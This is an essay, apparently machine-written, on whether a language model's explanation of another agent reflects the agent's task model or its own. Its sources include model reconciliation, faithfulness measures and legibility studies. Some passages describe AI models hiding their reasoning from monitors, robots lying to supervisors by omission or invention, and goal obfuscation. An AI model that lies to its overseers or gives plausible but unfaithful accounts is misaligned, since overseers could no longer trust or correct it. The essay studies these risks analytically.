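# Whose model of the task a language model's explanation of another agent reflects

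## What it means for an explanation to reflect someone's model

A general language model can explain what another AI system is doing, such as a robot's planner, a chess engine, or a network trained by trial and error. Many of these systems act without giving reasons, so the people who depend on them must get the reasons elsewhere. But the language model has its own picture of the task, drawn from its training data and prompt, and it can describe that picture fluently whether or not the other system works that way.

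*Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from a simulated search and rescue. A medic who heals victims and an engineer who clears rubble move through a 4 × 5 grid of rooms. For part of the study, the researchers made both explore every room before helping anyone. At one point the medic walks east towards an unexplored room, although another room holds a victim. GPT-4, the language model in the study, explains that the medic is prioritising the exploration of unknown areas. When a user asks about the victim, GPT-4 replies that the medic either did not observe the victim or left the victim out of its decision, which could be a flaw in its algorithm.

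Both replies sound reasonable, and the user has no way to check either. GPT-4 had no access to the medic's policy, the rule by which the medic picks an action in each state. It had a short list of conditions from a decision tree that the researchers had trained to imitate the policy, and they write only that the medic "may" have reasoned with those conditions. The prompt also included a note that anything important but missing from the list might not matter to the medic. The reply about the victim may therefore report something about the policy, or it may just restate the prompt.

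When the system is itself a language model, people have also been able to read the reasoning it writes down as it works. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, with no written working, solve mathematics problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models.

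### Agent, overseer and reader

In the rescue scene, the medic's policy is the *agent*, the system whose behaviour needs explaining. GPT-4 is the *overseer*, the language model that explains the agent. The user is the *reader*, who receives the explanation and relies on it. Each has a model of the task, which covers what actions are possible, what they lead to, what resources they use and what counts as success. These models are M_agent, M_overseer and M_reader. The medic's walk looks odd to the reader because a medic goes to a victim first in M_reader, but explores first in M_agent.

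Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, have made this kind of distinction for years. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes a robot's model of its own goals and abilities from a human's model of the robot, and traces the wish for an explanation to a mismatch between the two. The remedy it studies is model reconciliation, which corrects the human's model until the robot's plan makes sense in it. The robot in that setting explains itself and can consult its own model, whereas an overseer explains another agent, so its explanation may come from M_agent or from M_overseer. The second case is *projection*, in which the overseer presents its own assumptions about the task as if they were the agent's.

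### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual way to write down such a task is as a Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

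An *action value* measures how good one action is in one state. It is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on the first step and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose the discount γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 10 points for healing a victim, whom the medic can reach and heal on its third step if it walks west. Going west is then worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. A first step east adds two moves, one out and one back, so the medic heals the victim on the fifth step and the action is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6. The best policy therefore goes west. If the 10 points instead come from entering an unexplored room three steps to the east, the two values swap and the best policy goes east, even though the map, the moves and the discount are the same. Someone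 watching the medic sees only its states and actions, not these numbers.

"Model" here means the whole description, including rewards. This is broader than the common term "world model", which has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from learned simulators to generative video models.

### What an agent's model is when the agent has none on file

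For a classical planner, M_agent is a definite object. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a planning problem by a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the cost. The planner computes its plan from that function, which anyone with access can inspect.

A trained network has nothing comparable. It turns input numbers into an action using unlabeled weights, so any description of its model of the task requires interpretation.

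One interpretation defines M_agent as the task description under which the agent's behaviour would be optimal. For the medic that explores first, M_agent would be a task in which exploring first is the best strategy. We can apply this interpretation without looking inside the network, but it doesn't identify a unique M_agent, since every policy is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. It also can't distinguish mistakes from unusual priorities, so if a medic passes by a victim because its training went wrong, the interpretation treats that as what the task rewards.

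How much behaviour can pin down depends on what the investigator already knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, set out the options neatly. Planning starts from a world model and a goal and derives a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Their own result covers the remaining case: given the policy and the goal, they recover the world model, meaning the probabilities with which actions change the state. Their procedure offers the agent a series of either-or goals. A competent agent picks the option with the better chance of success, so its choices leak information about the probabilities. If the agent handles goals of up to n successive steps, and its success rate falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

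√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an even chance (P = 0.5), δ = 0.1 and n = 51, that comes to about 0.105. The paper proves that no procedure recovers anything useful from agents that only pursue immediate outcomes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents.

This is a strong reason to think that capable networks hold something worth calling a model. It is less useful for the medic, because the procedure needs an agent that accepts many different goals and the medic's policy has one built in. The guarantee also depends on the agent's competence, so it is weakest for poor agents and rare events, where people most want an explanation. It also does not show whether the network uses the recovered information as a planner would.

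The other interpretation relies on interventions. Experimenters change one thing, in the input or inside the network, and see whether the action changes. If they delete the victim from the medic's observation and the medic still walks east, the victim played no part in that step. Sreedharan and colleagues build this idea into what they call a sound explanation. If a bank's system refuses a loan for lack of collateral, and the applicant then produces collateral, the system should approve the loan. Interventions get closer to causes than the backward reading does. But they reveal only the effects of the changes experimenters tried, in the states where they tried them, and a list of the inputs that matter doesn't by itself identify the agent's goal. An altered input may also be unlike anything the network was trained on, in which case the network's response may be poor evidence of its ordinary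 behaviour.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it states what actually produced the agent's behaviour, and *plausible* if its audience finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often conflated the two, and that human judges can assess only plausibility. Judges who understood the system well enough to assess faithfulness would not need the explanation.

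An explanation that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its supposed reasons for an answer. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers.

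A correct argument can also be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes an accurate account of the system's decision process from a sound argument for solving the task. A capable overseer risks giving the second instead of the first. A language model that knows a lot about rescue work can give an excellent reason for walking east that is true of the building but isn't why the medic walked east.

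Language models tend to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this to how developers train them, and Sreedharan and colleagues worried early about systems that would use GPT-3 to produce whatever explanation satisfied the user. Readers offer little protection against this. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, a follow-up to the medic study, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had compared explanations of the same behaviour. Some acknowledged that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the one that did, because it could have been true of some other agent.

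Faithfulness is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. It also can't be observed directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the available measures as proxies, each with its own assumptions. The most natural proxy is prediction, because a good explanation of the agent should help someone anticipate what the agent will do next.

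### Why only disagreement can tell the models apart

Prediction works as a test only in some situations. In the medic example, suppose the victim is inside the unexplored room, three steps east. A medic that cares about victims walks east, and so does a medic that cares about exploration. Each action has the same value for both medics. An overseer that projects "it is going to the victim" onto the explorer will therefore predict every step to the door correctly.

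The point is general. Take two accounts of the agent, one built on M_agent and one on M_overseer. Each time the agent acts, the evidence between the accounts is the ratio

P(action | M_agent) / P(action | M_overseer).

When the two models give the same prediction, the ratio is 1, so even a thousand such observations leave the odds unchanged. Only a *disagreement case*, a situation in which the two models predict different things, can change the odds.

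Zhang and colleagues (2025) picked out ambiguous states, in which an agent that clears rubble and rescues victims immediately ("Rescue") and an agent that explores first ("Search") take the same action now but different actions next. A human expert then graded GPT-4's explanations, 20 for each combination of behaviour and method. Some came from a prompt with no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the step in question, and others from a prompt with sample states and actions from the agent's policy. When the agent was following Rescue, both of these kinds of explanation identified its strategy and goal 60 to 75% of the time. When it was following Search, they were right at most 5% of the time, because they reflected how GPT-4 expected the agent to behave.

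The predictions followed the same pattern. For Rescue agents, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 80% of ambiguous cases both without behavioural evidence and with the samples, and in 85% with rules distilled from the policy. An evaluator who tested only Rescue agents would have concluded that evidence about the policy hardly mattered. For Search agents, the figures were 30% without behavioural evidence, 5% with the samples and 90% with the rules.

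Twenty explanations per combination is a small sample, and GPT-4 is an old model, but a newer experiment shows the same effect with a different method. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate in pairs, each with a private table of how much it valued five issues. The researchers then showed fixed transcripts to a language model that had not taken part and asked it what one negotiator valued most. This model also had a table of its own, which was irrelevant to the question. It named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's and 51.6% when it did not, even though the transcript was identical. Someone who tested only matching tables would have mistaken those 15 points for insight into the negotiator. The models' stated confidence barely differed between right answers, where it averaged 0.537, and wrong ones, where it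 averaged 0.520.

However, language models do not always project. Psychologists have long used a similar disagreement case, the false-belief test. A character puts an object in one place, someone moves it while the character is away, and the subject has to say where the character will look. If nobody moved the object, a child could pass by reporting its real location. Yongsatianchot (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, ran a version of this test that also measures how much the subject's own knowledge distorts the answer, as it does in people. GPT-5 put nearly all its probability on the answer that matched the character's belief and showed no such distortion. One likely reason for the difference is that a false-belief story states what the character saw, while a negotiator's priorities have to be inferred from offers. If so, models project when evidence about the agent is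 thin or hard to use.

Passing a disagreement case rules out only one rival. An explanation can predict the agent's unusual choice and still misdescribe how the agent arrived at it. Inferring matching reasons from matching decisions requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two systems make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They find that much of the literature relies on this assumption, but they do not defend it.

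An experiment in which one system explains another therefore has to establish three things. The first is what information the overseer received, because an overseer given only a task description and a single action has little to draw on except its own model of the task. The second is how the experimenters distinguished the overseer's model from the agent's. If the two models agree on every test case, a high score is no evidence that the explanation is faithful to the agent. The third is whose model the explanation reflected, which may be neither the overseer's nor the agent's. For example, when GPT-4 explained the medic's behavior from a decision tree, its explanation could at most be faithful to the tree.

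## Model reconciliation in the case of a robot that tucks its arm

Researchers can inspect a classical planner's model, so they have used such planners to study what an explanation has to change in the reader's understanding of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) does this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a torso it can raise and lower.

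Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives anywhere, or it may topple over. In its model of the task, both are *preconditions* of moving, which means they must hold before the action can start. The tuck action achieves both, because it lowers the torso so that the arm can rest on the base. A separate crouch action lowers only the torso. To carry a block from one place to another, the planner produces four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, and put down the block. If every action has a cost of 1, this plan has a cost of 4, the lowest possible in M_agent.

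The person watching has a simpler picture. In M_reader, moving needs no preparation, and tucking folds the arm without lowering the torso. The cheapest plan there is to pick up the block, move and put it down, at a cost of 3, so the tuck looks like a wasted step. The reader is missing three facts:

- Moving requires a tucked arm (the arm rule).
- Moving requires a lowered torso (the torso rule).
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso (the tuck effect).

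The arm rule is enough to explain the plan. Once the reader knows it, the three-step plan no longer works, and Fetch's four steps are the best available. The torso rule is just as true, but on its own it makes matters worse. The reader now expects Fetch to crouch, doesn't know that tucking does this, and concludes that Fetch's plan cannot work at all. With only three missing facts, we can go through every combination:

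| Facts the reader has learned | Cheapest plan in the reader's model | Fetch's plan in that model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 steps | Works, but costs 4 |
| Arm rule | 4 steps, with a tuck | Optimal |
| Torso rule | 4 steps, with a crouch | Fails |
| Tuck effect | 3 steps | Works, but costs 4 |
| Arm rule and torso rule | 5 steps, with a tuck and a crouch | Fails |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | 4 steps, with a tuck | Optimal |
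| Torso rule and tuck effect | 4 steps, with a tuck or a crouch | Optimal (tied) |
| All three | 4 steps, with a tuck | Optimal |

Telling a reader more true facts about the robot does not always help them understand its plan. A reader who knows the arm rule understands the plan, but no longer understands it after also learning the torso rule.

### Explanation as a search over model edits

Write C(π, M) for the cost of a plan π in a model M, counting it as infinite if the plan fails there, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A *model reconciliation problem* consists of M_agent, M_reader and a plan π that is optimal for the agent:

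C(π, M_agent) = C*(M_agent)

The plan needs explaining when C(π, M_reader) is greater than C*(M_reader), as with Fetch, where 4 is greater than 3. An explanation is a set of edits that turns M_reader into a new model, M_edited, in which the plan is closer to optimal than it was before. The explanation is *complete* if the plan becomes fully optimal:

C(π, M_edited) = C*(M_edited)

Chakraborti and colleagues break each model into elementary facts about the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. An edit adds or removes one fact. Their algorithm starts from M_reader and, at each step, examines the unexamined model with the fewest edits. It computes the lowest-cost plan in that model and stops if the agent's plan costs no more. Otherwise it generates every model with one more edit and continues. To save time, it first tries edits that affect actions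 in the agent's plan or in the plan that currently looks best.

The search takes a lot of computation because n differences allow 2ⁿ edited models, and each one is a new planning problem to solve. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with ten.

A planner could skip the search and list every difference between its model and the reader's. This *model patch explanation* is complete and easy to compute, but it can be long. A *plan patch explanation* covers only the differences that concern actions in the plan. For Fetch it would be no shorter, since all three missing facts are about tucking or moving, which are both in the plan. It can also leave the reader unconvinced. Suppose the reader also believed that Fetch could throw the block to its destination. Throwing isn't in the plan, so a plan patch wouldn't correct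 that belief, and the reader would still think throwing was the better plan.

The *minimally complete explanation* is the shortest one that makes the plan optimal. For Fetch it is the arm rule alone, but the table shows that adding the torso rule makes the plan no longer optimal. The *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one for which the plan stays optimal whatever further true facts are added. The algorithm finds it by searching backwards from M_agent for the largest set of facts from which any combination can be left out while the plan stays optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues give the torso rule plus the tuck effect as the answer for Fetch. According to the table, the arm rule plus the tuck effect also works, and they note that the answer need not be unique.

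Their pair also leaves the reader with a false belief. A reader who knows the torso rule and the tuck effect, but not the arm rule, will think that Fetch could have crouched instead of tucking. The plan counts as explained because it ties for optimal, but acting on that belief could topple the robot.

How many differences these shorter explanations leave out depends on the task. The researchers made readers' models by deleting preconditions and effects at random from standard planning problems. A minimally complete explanation needed only one or two of the ten differences in a planetary rover problem, but at least four of the five in a delivery problem.

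The method assumes that the planner knows M_reader and that the reader can work out optimal plans as well as the planner. Sreedharan and colleagues relax the first assumption. If the planner is unsure about k facts in the reader's model, the reader might have any of 2ᵏ models, and the planner can look for one explanation that works in all of them or ask questions to narrow them down. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations need optimal plans. In hybrid systems, which mix discrete actions with continuous change, optimal planning is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

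### The condition an overseer cannot check

Every edit so far has been true of Fetch because the search can add a fact only if M_agent contains it, and remove a fact only if M_agent lacks it. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) states as a separate requirement that the facts an explanation adds must be a subset of the facts in the robot's model.

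In a complete explanation, therefore, the plan is optimal in the reader's edited model (the *sense condition*) and every edit agrees with M_agent (the *truth condition*). Anyone with the plan, the reader's model and a planner can check the sense condition, but checking the truth condition requires information about M_agent.

In these papers the robot explains itself, so the point about an overseer here is inferred from their definitions and is not one of their results. An overseer without access to M_agent can still meet the sense condition, but the edits must then agree with M_overseer instead of M_agent, which is projection in formal terms.

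Suppose a language model sees Fetch's four steps and explains that the robot has to finish with its arm stowed, ready for the next job. If a tucked arm is added to the goal in M_reader, the shortest plan has four steps, so Fetch's plan becomes optimal and the sense condition holds. But the explanation is false, since the only goal in M_agent is to get the block to its destination. It is also dangerous, because in the reader's new model Fetch could just as well tuck its arm after moving. A disagreement case would expose the error. If the job ended with the arm reaching for a shelf, a reader who believed the explanation would expect Fetch to drive without tucking, but Fetch would tuck first.

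An overseer can also be right without access to M_agent. The manual for Fetch is public, and a language model may have learned the arm rule from it. Its explanation would then be true of an ordinary Fetch but would still come from M_overseer. To test for this, an experimenter could give the robot a heavier base, so that it no longer needed to tuck its arm, and have the overseer predict the robot's next plan from the same information as before.

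Planning researchers have considered dropping the truth condition. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati define a "persuasion process" that takes only the reader's model and the agent's decision as inputs, and outputs a model in which the decision is optimal. The definition no longer includes M_agent. An overseer that sees only an agent's behaviour has no more than those two inputs to work with.

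In their example, a robot in a damaged building has to photograph a swimming pool and takes a roundabout route. Its supervisor, who has the original blueprint, asks why. An honest answer has to mention two places where there is rubble. The robot could instead claim that there is no door between the engine room and the pool, denying part of its own model (a lie of omission), or that rubble blocks the door, inventing an obstacle (a lie of commission). Either lie takes one edit instead of two. If explanations no longer have to be true, a preference for short ones can therefore favour a false one.

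Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that someone has to program such lies, apart from the omissions in any short explanation. That is fair for a planner, which has its own model and would have to disregard it. An overseer without M_agent can produce the same false statements without being programmed to. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also point out that lying takes more computation, because a search for lies covers every combination of facts in either model, while an honest search covers only the differences between the two. The extra computation may not be a safeguard against a language model, which can produce a familiar reason without searching through edits.

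An explanation can meet the truth condition and still be unfaithful, because a fact can be true in M_agent without having played any part in the planning. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked people about this in an imagined building search. Three groups of about 50 people each judged explanations given by a human to a human, by a robot to a human, or by a human to a robot. One explanation was accurate but described the map at a level the planner had never used. When a human explained to a human, more than half approved of it and 15% objected. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when the robot was the explainer. People were more divided about a white lie, though about 60% approved when the listener was a robot.

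### What people do with true explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a simulated search and rescue, in a sequel with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The robot and its human commander had different maps because rubble had closed some paths.

In one study, students played the robot. Each explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve students had to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the two maps. Another ten had to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimally complete explanation. The students generally agreed that map corrections were necessary but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many also wrote notes, some comparing the plan's cost with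 a specific alternative's.

In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal or merely workable, on 12 maps each. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 each time they asked for an explanation. People who asked for an explanation were mostly right, even when it was a plan patch that showed only that the plan would work. This suggests that they weren't simply taking any explanation as a sign that the plan was optimal, though doing so would have worked for complete explanations, because after one of those the plan was always optimal.

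Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of comparing routes, since people are not optimal planners. Giving people the plans they expect, a goal known as explicability, raised the average plan cost to 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans.

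Zakershahrak and colleagues tested whether spreading an explanation over the course of a plan helps. Their participants supervised a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles, and marked each of its actions as questionable or not. Two of the 30 actions were random ones the researchers had inserted. Accuracy was 0.80 when participants got a minimally complete explanation at the start, and between 0.85 and 0.87 when the explanation came in parts, each shortly before the actions it concerned. Splitting the explanation at random lowered accuracy to 0.75, so the timing mattered.

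However, these figures cover only 94 of the 150 participants, because the researchers excluded everyone who failed to spot the two random actions. The gain therefore comes from fewer false alarms. The study can't show whether explanations make people more likely to miss an action that is wrong, which is the greater danger when an explanation may be false.

Every explanation in both experiments was true of the robot. The results therefore show that people can use correct information about an agent's model, but not that they would notice a false correction that made the plan look just as good. In the Fetch example, the reader cannot notice a false correction until the robot does something unexpected.

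### Letting the reader ask

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a different approach, in which the planner does not need to know the reader's model. The reader asks a *contrastive* question, such as "why A rather than B?". The system turns B into a constraint, adds it to the planner's model and solves the problem again. The reader then compares the new plan with the original and can ask another question or add another constraint.

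To see what people ask, the researchers showed 15 participants videos of plans in three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and about 90% of the total were contrastive questions about a specific choice in the plan. Participants most often asked why the plan included an action at all (75 questions).

The reader likewise wants to know why Fetch tucks its arm rather than not tucking it. If tucking is forbidden, the planner finds no plan, because no other action in M_agent tucks the arm. The reader learns that the tuck is necessary but not why, though the planner didn't have to guess what the reader believed. Asking "why not crouch instead?" would also lead to no plan, and the reader would still have to work out the rule about the arm.

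The approach is better suited to disagreements about constraints and preferences, such as when a reader would accept a longer route to avoid a certain corridor. Krarup and colleagues assume that the reader and the planner already share the goal, the names for things, and a rough account of what each action requires and does. Fetch's reader is wrong about what the actions do, and model reconciliation corrects this kind of error, provided that the planner's model of the reader includes it.

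Contrastive questions can also help an overseer that knows little about the task if it can pass the constraint to the agent's own planner, because the answer then comes from M_agent. An overseer that only imagines what the agent would do without tucking gets its answer from M_overseer, and again risks projecting its own model onto the agent.

### A language model that can read the robot's models

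The truth condition requires an explanation to match the agent's model, but that model can be wrong about the world. If a robot registers a closed drawer as open, a faithful explanation of why it won't open the drawer has to report the mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) allows for this in a formal account that separates what is true from what the agent knows. Reconciliation can then also go the other way, with the user correcting the agent.

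Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a system that does both. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments, who share control with it. When the robot doesn't offer an action the user expects, the user can ask why. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.2, then identifies where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's models. It isn't given a description of the user's beliefs, so it infers the relevant one from the question.

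The language model can read three things from the robot: a database of the objects the robot knows, a list of the objects it currently detects, and a model of its actions, including which ones it cannot perform at the moment and why. If a user asks why the robot can't pour from the thermos into the mug, the system goes through four checks:

1. It looks for the objects in the database. If one is missing, the robot doesn't know that kind of object.
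2. It looks for the action among those available now. If it is there, the robot can do it after all, and there is no real disagreement.
3. It looks for the objects among those the robot currently detects. If one is missing, the robot hasn't seen it.
4. It looks for the action among those that lack a precondition. If it is there, the explanation names the precondition, for example that the robot must first be holding the thermos. If not, the robot has never learned the action.

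The user can then object, for instance by saying that the microwave is open, and the system updates the robot's model to match.

The researchers tested the system on 40 recorded situations, each with a photograph, the robot's models and a user's question. They ran each one three times. An author and the language model itself marked the answers, and their marks agreed closely. The explanations were right every time when the robot had failed to detect an object, and 78.79% of the time in the 11 situations where an action lacked a precondition. Suggestions for fixing a detection problem, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view, were right 78.12% of the time.

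For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the photograph, the question and some general information about the robot, but not the robot's models. It did considerably worse at all three tasks. This comparison bears directly on whose model an explanation reflects, because only the overseer's access to M_agent changed. Without that access, the overseer had to guess from the photograph what the robot had registered, and a mug can be in plain view there but missing from the robot's list.

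Some of the overseer's assumptions remained even when it had access to M_agent. Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from the names in the robot's files. The kitchen cabinet was named "ikea_bagganas" there, after the product, and the language model sometimes took it for an IKEA bag. It had the right entry but interpreted the name using its own associations. When the researchers added a short dictionary of unusual names, accuracy on these questions rose from 78.79% to 92.42%.

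The test was small, and the researchers have not yet studied whether the explanations help users. The robot's models also suited the method unusually well, since each symbol stood for something with an ordinary English name, and a dictionary cannot help when there are no words for an agent's concepts.

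## A language model standing in for a human observer of robots

A robot can choose a plan that already fits the reader's model instead of correcting that model. It must then predict how its behaviour will look to the person watching, and some researchers have proposed asking a language model. The language model then needs an accurate estimate of M_reader, here the observer's beliefs about the robot.

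### Four measures of how behaviour looks

Sreedharan and colleagues define three measures that all depend on the observer's model. *Explicability* is how close a plan comes to one that the observer expects. If D(π, π′) is the distance between two plans, the explicability of a plan π is

E(π) = −min D(π, π′)

where π′ ranges over the plans that the observer expects. Any score that rises and falls with this one will also do. The distance might count the actions on which two plans differ, or compare their costs in M_reader. By the second measure, Fetch's four-step plan scores −1, because the observer expected three steps.

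*Predictability* concerns what comes next. The observer knows the goal, has seen the first part of the plan and has to guess the rest:

predictability = 1 / (number of ways to complete the plan in M_reader)

Suppose Fetch can reach its destination by a left or a right route, each five steps long. An observer would find either route perfectly explicable, but until Fetch moves there are two ways to complete the plan, so the score is 1/2. After one step to the left, only one sensible completion remains, so the score is 1.

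*Legibility* matters when the observer doesn't know the goal. It rises as the behaviour rules out alternatives:

legibility = 1 / (ambiguity among the goals that still fit the behaviour)

The simplest measure of ambiguity is the number of such goals. *Goal obfuscation* is the opposite of legibility. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it fits at least k goals, namely the true one and k − 1 decoys:

number of goals that fit the behaviour ≥ k

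### What an observer infers from a moving robot

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled how people interpret a robot's movements. The observer in their model assumes that the robot is efficient. If the observer knows the goal, it expects the robot to take a direct path there. If it doesn't, it favours the goal that the robot's path so far would reach most efficiently.

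A later paper, by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, gives the second inference as a probability. Slightly rearranged, it is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−detour to G)

where P(G) is the probability that the observer gave to goal G before the robot moved, and

detour to G = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G.

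Suppose a robot starts 10 steps from each of two goals, and each step costs 1. After 4 steps, it has 6.5 steps left to the left goal and 8.5 to the right one. The detour is 4 + 6.5 − 10 = 0.5 for the left goal and 4 + 8.5 − 10 = 2.5 for the right. An observer who started with equal probabilities now gives the left goal

e^(−0.5) / (e^(−0.5) + e^(−2.5)) ≈ 0.88.

These distances fit a robot that swings out to the left, away from the right goal, when the two goals lie about 34 degrees apart. If it had gone straight for the left goal, it would have been 6 steps from that goal and about 7.05 from the other, and the observer would have given the left goal a probability of only 0.74. The swing adds at least half a step to the path. It makes the motion less predictable to someone who knows the goal but more legible to someone who doesn't, and experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa confirmed that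 the two properties can conflict. A full legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

A second observer has watched this robot go right nine times out of ten, and so starts with a probability of 0.1 for the left goal. After the same 4 steps, this observer gives the left goal 0.45 and still thinks the right one more likely. A third observer starts with equal probabilities but thinks the robot is careless about distance, so this observer counts each detour at half its length and gives the left goal 0.73.

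Legibility therefore depends on both the behaviour and the observer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) likewise notes that definitions of legibility in the research literature vary with how the observer makes inferences and what information it has.

The formula also covers obfuscation. If the robot takes 3 steps and is then 7 steps from each goal, both detours are zero, so every observer keeps the probabilities they started with.

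Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that when a robot exaggerated its motion beyond a certain point, people became confused and less confident about its goal. The formula can't represent this confusion, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals, however strange the motion. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version with an extra possibility, that none of the observer's models of the robot accounts for what it is doing.

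All of these calculations need a model of the observer. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that the earlier approaches it reviews used observer models researchers designed by hand. For a reaching arm, a preference for straight lines is a reasonable guess. Tasks such as running a port or searching a building have no equally simple default, so a language model trained on a lot of text about people's expectations looks like an attractive substitute for a hand-designed model.

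### GPT-4 as the observer

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as stand-ins for a human observer of a robot. "Theory of mind" is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. They imagined a robot that would describe its plan to the language model before acting, ask how a human would see it, and revise the plan if necessary.

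The study used 20 situations, one for each of the four measures in each of five domains: a Fetch robot carrying a block, a rover crossing a grid with blockades, a grid whose designer can place obstacles, a search and rescue mission, and a robot handling packages at a port. Each prompt described the robot, its goal and its plan, and defined the property being judged. The language model had to judge, for example, whether a human observer would find the plan explicable, and pick a reason from a list.

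The researchers asked 100 people the same questions, with 20 people for each domain. The participants also rated explanations that GPT-4 had written in its own words, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Property | Participants who agreed with the answer key, average of five domains | Range across domains | Average rating of GPT-4's explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicable | 44% | 30–60% | 3.47 |
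| Legible | 80% | 65–90% | 4.23 |
| Predictable | 83% | 75–90% | 4.00 |
| Obfuscatory | 75% | 55–90% | 4.08 |

On these plain prompts, GPT-4 did much better than chance. It beat GPT-3.5 on three of the four properties and tied with it on predictability. Verma and colleagues also compared the distribution of GPT-4's answers with the participants' and with the answer key, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The statistic was 0.04 for the participants and 0.30 for the key, so they concluded that GPT-4 was closer to people than to the key. But the statistic compares overall distributions, so it can't show that GPT-4 and the participants gave the same answers to the same questions. With 20 situations, it is also a weak test of similarity, since any difference below about 0.29 would not have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

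Oddly, fewer than half of the participants agreed with the key on explicability, which was mostly a yes-or-no question. In the Fetch situation, the answer in the key is that a human would find the plan inexplicable because tucking the arm seems unnecessary, but only 6 of 20 participants said so. The other 14 apparently assumed the robot had a good reason.

The key therefore records what planning researchers expect a lay observer to think, which isn't always what lay observers think. A language model could match the key by having read the researchers' papers, where the Fetch example had appeared since 2017. GPT-4 did call Fetch's plan inexplicable, but its explanation was about picking up the block, which it wrongly said was already at its destination. Participants gave this explanation 2.4 out of 5, the lowest rating of the 20.

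### Changing what the observer can see

Verma and colleagues then ran three further tests to see whether GPT-4's answers followed from the observer's situation.

The *inconsistent-belief test* added a sentence saying that the human observer could not see the robot, and offered "Can't say" as an answer. That was now the right answer in all 20 situations, but GPT-4 gave it in only one. It had read the robot's plan in the prompt and answered as if the observer knew it too. This resembles projection, except that GPT-4 attributed its own knowledge to the observer instead of the robot. The wording may have made the test harder, because the prompts addressed GPT-4 as the observer while telling it what the robot did.

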